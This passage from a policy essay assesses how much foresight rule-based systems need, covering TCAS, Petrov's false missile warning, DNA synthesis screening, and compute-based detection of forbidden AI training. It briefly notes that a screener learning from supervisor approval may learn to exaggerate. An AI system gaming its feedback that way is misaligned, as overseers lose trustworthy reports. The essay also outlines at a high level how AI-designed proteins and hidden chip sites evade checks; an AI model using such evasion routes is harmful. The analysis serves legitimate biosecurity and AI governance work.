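The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but that was not enough to save the aircraft. TCAS could reverse its commands if one crew did the opposite of what it was told, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers had added this condition to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust. The two aircraft descended at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS never reversed its commands. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists the same weakness in the reversal logic as a contributing factor in an accident at Yaizu, Japan, in 2001.

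The people who revise the rule had to close the gap. Engineers proposed a change in 2004, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes testing TCAS in simulated encounters designed to find its limits. European Union law now requires larger aircraft to carry the corrected version or a newer system from the ACAS X family, which Katz (2025) lists among the designs that regulators have accepted. As with the customs guardian's adjusted score, the rule writers did the looking ahead. The designers of ACAS X treated encounters as a Markov decision process and solved it in advance, so the onboard computer only has to look up the values of the possible commands in a table.

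### Five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system. Oko was meant to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide whether to retaliate (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier (National Park Service). Oko indicated one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm, and investigators later traced it to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

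According to Physics Today, Petrov's main reason was that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, not with five missiles. His judgement is grade 3 because it involved reasoning about an opponent's plan, although he was looking only minutes ahead. His other reasons were simpler. He distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. However, the radar could detect incoming missiles only some minutes after the satellites.

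A rule could have covered much of this. If the Soviet military had required radar to confirm a satellite warning before anyone treated it as an attack, an officer with no view of American strategy would have reached the same conclusion. Petrov's main reason would make a riskier rule. An enemy who learned that the Soviet Union dismissed attacks of five missiles could start with five aimed at its leaders, so whoever wrote the rule would have to anticipate that move.

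### When to obey the rule

The Tupolev's crew should have obeyed TCAS, and Petrov was right not to report the warning as an attack. The designers of TCAS had planned for the crew's situation, two converging aircraft with working equipment. The crew had no better information than the command, since they couldn't judge the Boeing's height by eye at night and the controller told them to look for it on the wrong side. But Oko's designers had not ruled out the reflections that caused the alarm, and Petrov had evidence from radar and from the size of the supposed attack that the system had failed.

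The worse mistake for the crew was also to ignore a real warning, whereas for the officer it was to report a false one. Suppose that an unnecessary climb does 1 unit of harm and a collision does 1,000. If climbing prevents the collision, a crew should obey an instruction to climb whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about 0.1%. Suppose also that a mistaken nuclear war does 1,000 units of harm, that Soviet leaders would launch on one reported attack in ten, and that failing to report a real attack immediately does 50 units. Reporting a false alarm then does 100 units of harm on average, so the officer should report an attack only if he thinks the chance that it is real exceeds two thirds. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have responded, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact values.

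Ignoring TCAS is also dangerous because the other crew is acting on the complementary command. A Tupolev pilot with excellent judgement might still have chosen to descend, and could have been right if the Boeing had stayed level. But the Boeing was descending because its crew trusted the rule. Petrov's decision to wait for better evidence did not disrupt any such coordination.

The table assigns grades to the steps of each duty. The missile column covers the warning itself, not the decision to retaliate.

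| Step | Asteroid defence | TCAS | Missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | 2 for tracking and pushing; 3 or 4 for control of the deflector | 2 | 3 |
| Noticing a case | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judging it | 2 | 1 | 1 for sensor faults; 3 for the enemy's intentions |
| Responding | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Revising the rule | 2, or 3 if misuse becomes likely | 2 | 3 |
| Planning horizon | Up to a century | Under a minute | Minutes |

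A fixed response is safest when its designers have tested the situations it will meet, a mistaken response does little harm, and nobody gains by triggering it falsely or evading it. The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS largely meets these conditions, since no airline wants its aircraft to collide. Automatic retaliation against a missile warning would meet none of them. A fixed rule can still be useful for missile warnings if its response is to seek confirmation, provided that waiting does less harm than acting on a false alarm. A flight crew has only five seconds to begin the manoeuvre TCAS commands, so waiting for confirmation would defeat the command's purpose.

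## Can fixed rules screen orders for synthetic DNA?

Researchers can order DNA online by sending a company a text file of the letters A, C, G and T, each standing for one nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA. The company makes the molecule and posts it to them. The danger is that somebody could order the DNA of a virus or toxin they could never obtain as a sample. Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and private companies then began working on ways to prevent misuse, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*.

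Fixed rules suit DNA screening better than missile warning, because a false alarm in screening delays a researcher by some days, while a false missile warning could start a war. But unlike TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, a DNA screener has to work against people with every reason to evade it.

### What happens to an order

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, describes how the company screens an order. It first checks the order for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If it finds one, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use, and then decides whether to make the DNA.

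The first check can be entirely mechanical. Under the US government's 2024 framework, companies were to examine every overlapping stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a stretch is a "sequence of concern" if its closest known match belongs to an agent on a government list, unless an identical sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism. The exception matters because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. This check is a grade 0 step, a fixed test on one item, because it requires only the order, a database and a list.

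Companies and officials have disagreed about how much to trust such a test. The 2010 US guidance also relied on the single best match. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that screens voluntarily, instead had a person read the full list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The officials acknowledged the criticism of their method but thought it would be hard to write clear, consistent criteria for when a person should take a second look.

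A rule writer can avoid part of that difficulty by setting the software to flag orders liberally and having people review the flagged ones. As an invented example, suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of them from people who intend harm. If its software catches nine of the ten and flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 1,009 orders, and fewer than one in a hundred of those will be malicious. Refusing every flagged order would turn away about 1,000 legitimate orders, including some from vaccine researchers who have good reasons to work on dangerous viruses. So someone has to review the customer as well as the sequence.

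Software can also do part of the customer screening, by comparing a name, an address and an institution with existing records. Deciding whether the customer has a good reason for the order is harder, and Gammack admits that it can involve subjective judgement. A reviewer has to ask whether someone with bad intentions would have given the same answers. This requires grade 3 foresight, predicting an adaptive opponent, but only for this one order.

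Regulators could take this judgement out of the sales process. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) propose in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* that researchers register the controlled sequences they need in advance, for instance by submitting a research plan that their institution has approved. The DNA company's software would then confirm the registration instantly, which is grade 0. Somebody must still judge the purpose, but a committee that knows the laboratory can do this better than a company with an order to fill.

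### What a single company cannot see

Adding up what one customer has bought over several months is grade 1, a fixed test with memory across items. A company can do this for its own sales, but it cannot see what the customer has bought from its competitors.

Edison and colleagues tested the voluntary system by ordering DNA related to controlled agents from 38 providers, with the knowledge of law enforcement. Of these, 36 shipped the DNA, and only one of those 36 asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work.

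The DNA that providers shipped in the exercise was legal to sell, and for most of them the exercise could not show whether their screening had missed the sequences or they had noticed them and shipped anyway. Several members of the industry consortium said afterwards that they had recognised what they were selling, and some added that they could not demand authorisation without losing customers to less careful firms. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the rules than against the software, because even a perfect test achieves little if companies usually ship the order after a match.

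Combining the companies' records would require no more foresight than keeping one company's, because the same fixed test would apply to a longer list. The obstacles are commercial and political. Customers don't want competitors to learn what they are working on, and no company wants to be the only one that delays orders. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* addresses the first problem by describing free, automated screening that keeps the contents of orders private. Persuading companies in many countries to use a shared system is a grade 4 task, but the system itself can stay at grade 1 once they have joined.

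### Proteins that no list contains

Screening against a list works best when a threat resembles something on it. DNA encodes proteins, and a protein's function depends largely on its shape. AI design tools can now propose proteins that differ greatly in sequence from a known toxin but have a similar shape, and so might still be toxic.

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues showed in the journal Science that some of these redesigned proteins could get past the screening software that DNA companies use. They ran the tests on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies had written and distributed fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

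In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested how well four repaired tools screened shorter pieces of DNA. They divided 5,505 sequences of redesigned proteins that would probably still work, and of the natural proteins they were based on, into about 700,000 pieces of various lengths. As a control, they added about 170,000 pieces from 1,036 harmless sequences.

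Two of the tools screened pieces as short as roughly 50 nucleotides about as well as whole sequences. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but updated versions of both did better.

Wittmann and colleagues scored the tools on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means every label is right and 0 is no better than chance. A tool that caught 90 of 100 dangerous sequences and wrongly flagged 20 of 100 harmless ones would score about 0.7. Scores for pieces of 50 nucleotides ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so two companies that both screen every order may provide quite different levels of protection.

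The test used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when whole, which favoured detection. It measured whether the tools still detected sequences when the pieces got shorter, and gives little indication of how many redesigned proteins escape detection altogether. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, which gave them access to the tools but also an interest in the result.

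A separate laboratory study using harmless proteins suggested that the design tools it tested could not yet make proteins that both work and differ enough from known ones to escape the repaired software. Wittmann and colleagues still expect screening by resemblance to become less effective as design tools improve.

The usual proposal is to screen for what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because physics and chemistry greatly restrict which proteins can work, and suggests starting with toxins, the easiest case. According to Wittmann and colleagues, no such tool was ready for real orders as of July 2026. They think reliably judging very short pieces of DNA would probably also require information about the customer and other orders.

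Predicting what a protein will do is grade 2, since the protein does not react to the forecast. The prediction may be extremely difficult, but the people who build the predictor would do most of the work. Once they have trained and frozen it, applying it to an order is again a fixed test on one item. A screener using it would know much more than one using a simple list, but would not have to look any further ahead.

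### How quickly the rule writers respond

Software companies repaired the 2025 weakness before it became public. The US government has been much slower. Its 2010 guidance was voluntary, and by 2017 people were questioning whether screening could remain feasible and effective, as DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall noted in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*.

The 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, with stricter requirements due in October 2026. On 5 May 2025, President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it. More than 400 days later, Ossoff (2026), a US senator, was still asking whether they had done so.

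Companies meanwhile faced the stricter requirements of the old framework. On 2 October 2026, eleven days before the deadline, the lawyer Ram pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that companies would have to start catching sequences that were dangerous because of what they do, and that the promised guidance for doing so had not appeared. If a regulator tells a rule-bound executor to stop "dangerous functions" without supplying a test for them, the executor can't comply just by following rules. It would have to devise the test itself, which is the rule writer's job.

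The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, eighteen months after the order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
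- These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must also check who their customers are, report any order that the software flags, and store their records for eight years or longer.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

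The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days and will be in full force in October 2027. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, and test suppliers and their software by trying to get past the screening. These are the parts of the duty that need foresight, and the policy assigns them to one agency instead of leaving them to hundreds of separate company decisions. However, NIST's duties depend on whether funding is available.

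The penalties also change what a short-sighted buyer will do. An institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Suppose a laboratory could save $200 by using an unapproved supplier, but its university would lose $50 million if caught. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of the penalty costs the university $500 on average, more than the saving. An administrator who never thinks about pandemics therefore has a reason to care where the DNA comes from. Like the adjusted scores at the port, the penalties make the present decision reflect some of the future harm.

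### Criticisms and replies

Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), relays reactions that *Science* collected from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whose group ran the test orders, welcomed the policy and expects it to make misuse harder. But he finds some of its key wording vague, thinks the length threshold leaves a gap, and objects that the policy covers only federally funded researchers. He also expects it to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers.

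Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries more about risks outside DNA orders. People can modify pathogens without synthesising DNA from scratch, and the policy applies only in the United States. Its rules for benchtop synthesisers cover only new machines, and it encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. She considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

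Supporters largely accept the complaint about coverage and want Congress to address it. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States receives no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a testing environment at NIST for biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

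A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and aim to get the result enacted early in the next Congress. NTI's version would require the Commerce Department to review the rules every two years, compared with at least every four under the new policy.

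Unusually, much of the regulated industry supports mandatory screening. Gammack argues that voluntary rules put careful firms at a disadvantage, because a firm that skips screening may win the order. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Established companies may also benefit from rules that are expensive for smaller competitors. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, as one of the risks.

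Some evidence suggests that legal compulsion increases screening. In 2024 it became widely known that French law covers certain pieces of synthetic DNA. Edison and colleagues report that the use of screening tools then rose markedly among providers serving French researchers, including some that had earlier declined free tools.

Gronvall's point about borders is harder to answer. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that the UK, the EU and New Zealand have also put forward guidance or legislation for systematic screening, but criticises such efforts for still focusing on known agents. Hopkins thinks that American rules could spread in practice, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to screen. That seems plausible for large exporters, but American rules give a company that sells only in its home market no reason to change. Better DNA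 screening won't block other ways of making pathogens, so Gronvall's case for vaccines and hospital preparedness stands even if screening works perfectly.

### Which steps need foresight

| Step | Grade | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | 3 | Choosing the lists, thresholds and penalties with evaders in mind |
| Noticing a case | 0 for one order; 1 across orders and companies | Comparing sequences; adding up records |
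| Judging it | 0 for the sequence; 3 for the customer's purpose, or 0 if registration settles it | Applying the list; deciding whether to believe the customer |
| Responding | 0 | Shipping, holding, refusing or reporting |
| Revising the rule | 3 | Anticipating new designs and new ways around the rule |

Setting the rule is grade 3 even when the science is settled, because the rule writer, unlike someone screening individual orders, must also decide what to make public. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, published by the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, want 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. Someone who placed a dangerous order with a random provider would then fail nine times out of ten, but someone who knew which providers were lax could go straight to one. They therefore also want policies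 and disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which companies might let an order through.

Daily screening needs very little foresight. A myopic system could compare sequences, check registrations and hold flagged orders if someone else maintains the lists, links the records and anticipates new designs. Freezing the system's rule would be safer still, because a screener that learns from its supervisor's approval may learn to exaggerate.

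If the people who maintain the system stop work, the screener will keep approving orders at the usual rate, and a dangerous sequence that it misses will look like any other order. The new US policy gives NIST the job of maintaining the list and testing the software against attempts to defeat it. The policy only partly combines companies' records. Verified screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, which can compare reports from different companies but won't see orders that nobody flagged.

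## Can fixed rules detect forbidden AI training?

An inspector visiting a data centre can't see what kind of AI model its owner is training there, whereas a DNA company can read the sequence a customer has ordered. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a model meant for crime needs the same hardware as a beneficial one and differs at most in its code and data. Most proposals for detecting forbidden training therefore start with the amount of computation, which an inspector can measure.

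Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, until the answers are good. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, called floating-point operations (FLOP). A rule might require a licence for any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, in the hope that the most dangerous models need at least that much computation.

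Neither the United States nor the European Union forbids a training run just because it is large. American rules restrict who may buy or rent advanced chips, and European law places extra duties on the developers of large models. Bans and licences exist only in proposals, but governments would need many of the same tools to enforce them as they need to enforce the current rules.

### Why computing power can be monitored

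An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes an average of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 30,000 chips would finish it in about 96 days.

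Such a site is hard to miss. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power demand of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so 30,000 would draw around 30 megawatts day and night. All of that power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is visible from above.

The chips also come from very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. DNA screening has no such bottleneck, since dozens of companies sell synthetic DNA and some laboratories can make their own.

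A monitoring system has to track new chips as they leave the factory, watch known sites, and find hidden chips. The first two tasks are largely counting and comparing, but finding hidden chips requires other methods.

### Knowing where the chips are

A chip register would record the serial number, owner and site of every AI chip. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one, but no international register exists yet. Using public information, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them, but found the sites of only 15%.

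Koopmanschap and Barten expect that better records would identify the owners of most of the rest but leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips could carry out about 33 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once if somebody could bring them together. Smuggling adds to the gap. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. If those chips matched the H100 and were all in one place, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three weeks.

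Location checks are meant to reveal when a chip has left its registered site. Liberal.gr's *Μπορεί η «επαλήθευση τοποθεσίας» να σταματήσει το λαθρεμπόριο στα τσιπ Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης;* ("Can 'location verification' stop the smuggling of AI chips?") explains that satellite positioning works badly for this because people can fake the signals, which also often don't get through a data centre's walls. Some experts prefer to send the chip a message from a server at a known location and time the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Someone could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but they couldn't make it seem closer because they couldn't make the signal travel faster.

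This is a grade 0 step. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, doubts that it would work in practice. He argues that smugglers could reroute or disable the signals, and that a location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore might be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. The timing method partly answers his first point, because rerouting a signal adds delay and a chip that signs its answers with a secret key is harder for another machine to impersonate. It doesn't answer the second, because a forbidden customer could still use a chip that is at its registered location.

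The United States is moving towards requiring location checks on exported advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking these chips. In March 2026, a House committee approved a version that would also require chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

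The act's strength will depend on which method the department chooses. The draft allowed facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Trade groups also object that mandatory tracking would drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

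Nvidia has since begun to require something similar. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software collects data from the servers and sends it to Nvidia, and on newer chips it also verifies the chips' identity cryptographically (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). It covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of Epoch's worldwide count. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it has announced no penalties for customers who don't comply.

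### Knowing what the chips are doing

A developer can rent chips over the internet instead of owning them. The cloud company knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so it could add up the hours and report anyone who approaches a limit. This is a grade 1 step. Several of the proposed international agreements would require cloud companies to check who their customers are or report how much computing power they use.

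The rule now in force restricts customers based on their nationality, not their total computing use. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chip clusters large enough to train advanced models. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department further powers to stop Chinese companies from renting overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

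To find out what the owner of a large site has trained, inspectors would need records that the owner can't easily fake. Shavit's early design works as follows:

1. At random moments, each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that in practice only those exact weights would produce.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights along the way.
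3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. The owner hands over the transcript for each fingerprint, in a form that protects trade secrets. The inspectors check that the training it describes would really have produced those weights.
5. They compare the run with the rule, for example by adding up its FLOP.

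An owner who refuses to cooperate gives the inspectors reason to suspect a violation, as in a financial audit. The design works only if it is very difficult to invent a false transcript that leads to the same weights. Shavit considers this plausible but leaves it as an open problem.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used 4% of an owner's chips, inspecting one chip at random would miss it 96% of the time, but inspecting 60 would miss it less than 10% of the time. Shavit's full calculation also allows for chips that happened not to save a fingerprint. Inspectors would need about 60 inspections a year for a 90% chance of detecting, within a month, a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by an owner of 100,000 H100s. They would need about 6,000 if they had 10 million chips to choose from. To detect a run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that took about 400 times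 less computation, they would need 2.4 million inspections from the same 10 million chips.

Random selection is also a fixed rule. Every chip on the register is equally likely to be selected, so inspectors don't have to guess which chips an owner wants to hide, though they do need the register to be complete.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. He assumed the world had 10 million chips. Under his other assumptions, the 20.2 million that Epoch has counted would require about twice as many inspectors, which would still be a small agency.

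*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six ways to check what a developer is doing. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These human methods could begin with relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress on many open problems. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions for watching known sites as unfinished, so inspecting training records remains a proposal.

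### Where laws and drafts set the limit

The table lists published thresholds and the number of H100s that a training run of each size would need, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Total FLOP | Where the figure appears | Chips for 96 days | Chips for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | A ban in the strictest international draft | 300 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | Extra duties in the EU; a ban in one draft and licensing in two others | 3,000 | 800 |
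| 10²⁶ | A US executive order of 2023 and two California bills | 30,000 | 7,900 |
| 10²⁷ | Bans in two drafts | 300,000 | 79,000 |

*Position* (Osogami, 2025) reviews the EU and earlier American compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must meet obligations such as providing technical documentation. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models above the same threshold to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The state adopted the threshold a year later in a milder law, SB 53.

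Koopmanschap and Barten found specific thresholds in only four of the eight international proposals they compared. Two drafts would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require licences for runs from 10²⁵ FLOP. The strictest draft would monitor runs from 10²² FLOP and any group of more than 16 H100 chips. Governments have adopted none of these drafts.

By taking a year instead of three months, a developer can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 7,900 chips instead of 30,000, as the last column shows. A cap on how many operations a site can perform each second would make such a run take longer, and three of the four drafts include some limit of this kind. Such a cap is also easier to check, because an inspector can calculate a site's maximum rate from the number and type of its chips without knowing what they have been used for.

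### How a threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. By that second year, a developer with 30,000 chips could reach it in 11 days, and one with 3,300 chips could reach it in 96 days. If the limit is still 10²⁶ FLOP, neither developer has to report the training.

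Estimates of the rate vary widely. A common estimate for improvements in training methods alone is threefold a year. Changes made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, may multiply that by about three again, to about tenfold a year. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same capability, since a newer model trained with less compute may match an older one on exam questions but do worse on long tasks.

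The difference matters within a few years. At threefold a year, a 96-day run that now needs 30,000 chips would need 10,000 after one year and 1,000 after about three. At tenfold a year, it would need 10,000 after six months and 1,000 after a year and a half. Faster chips would further reduce the number needed.

Lowering the limit as training becomes more efficient also means that inspectors must check more chips. In Shavit's example of an owner with 100,000 chips, inspectors check about 60 a year. If the same capability takes nine times less computation two years later, they must check about 540. The extra checks don't require more foresight, but the number of developers who could break the rule also grows.

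A rule writer could lower the limit automatically, say by two thirds every year. The executor would then need only the date to work out the current limit. But if efficiency improved tenfold a year, after two years training the dangerous capability would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the limit, at 1.1 × 10²⁵, would be eleven times too high. If progress were slower than expected, the limit would fall too far and catch more harmless projects. The EU AI Act instead lets the European Commission amend its figure as algorithms and hardware improve.

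Revising the threshold mostly requires a grade 2 forecast, but a strict limit on computation complicates that forecast by giving developers an extra reason to look for more efficient methods. If the limit speeds up the research that makes it obsolete, a forecast based on past progress will underestimate future progress.

### Undeclared sites and divided runs

Methods for checking known chips don't help with undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can mostly find sites with 10,000 H100s or more, because buildings of that size rarely have so much cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks much like that of a hospital or an office. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

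The number of places to check also grows as sites get smaller. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as the smallest of these sites. When owners actively hide their chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undeclared sites holding 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

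A system can apply a rule such as "investigate every unexplained use of more than 10 megawatts" without modelling anybody. But someone who knows the rule can stay below the threshold, and investigators must then work out where a developer who wants to avoid notice would go, which is a grade 3 task.

A developer might also divide one run among several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider exempting sites with too few chips for a large run, but warn that better distributed training methods could make small sites useful in combination. If all the sites are registered and the records show which run each belongs to, a system can add up their work at grade 1, as it could add up DNA orders from several companies. It is harder to detect that apparently unrelated sites are cooperating. Shavit proposes treating all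 the world's chips as one stock and sampling from it, which requires many more inspections and still misses unregistered chips.

Informants can partly replace this kind of foresight. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An informant whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected. Investigators with a good tip don't need to predict where the chips are, because the informant already knows. But tips will probably become rarer as sites shrink, because smaller sites employ fewer people who might talk.

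### Computation at the time of use

A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses after training. An AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, may explore many possible plans before choosing one, and more computation lets it explore more. Osogami argues that a limit on training FLOP can therefore be misleading for such agents.

He sees problems with a matching limit on computation during use. The cost of that computation varies greatly between models, agents can store and reuse results, and it is unclear where one use ends and the next begins. He would instead limit how many consecutive actions an agent may take on its own. In the simplest version, an agent could take T consecutive actions if sequences of T − 1 actions had proved to carry very low risk in practice.

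Counting actions is only grade 1, but it requires access to the agent, which chip inspectors don't normally have. The rule also depends on risk rising gradually. A long record of safe 999-action sequences would be little help if an agent could do serious harm only with the thousandth action.

Defenders of compute monitoring can reply that large-scale use also leaves traces. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to cover mass deployment as well as training, if the deployment uses thousands of chips for months. Shavit suggests that inspectors could identify a model in use by fingerprints of its weights, much as they would during training.

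This reply doesn't cover small-scale use. Shavit acknowledges that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, others could copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. He considers monitoring every personal computer unacceptable, so he focuses on the training run. If a developer can train a model below the limit and make it dangerous by letting it compute for longer in use, Shavit's system might miss both the training and the use.

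The objection weakens the case for FLOP thresholds more than the case for tracking chips. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that works on a problem for a day may be more dangerous than one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that answers immediately, so ranking them by training compute can put them in the wrong order. But anyone training or running models on a very large scale still needs a lot of chips, which a register would show.

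### Which steps need foresight

| Step | Grade | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | 2 for the threshold; 3 for closing ways around it; 4 for an international agreement | Estimating how much computation a dangerous capability needs; anticipating evasion; persuading rival states to accept inspectors |
| Noticing a case | 1 for registered chips; 3 for hidden ones | Adding up chips and hours; working out where somebody might hide |
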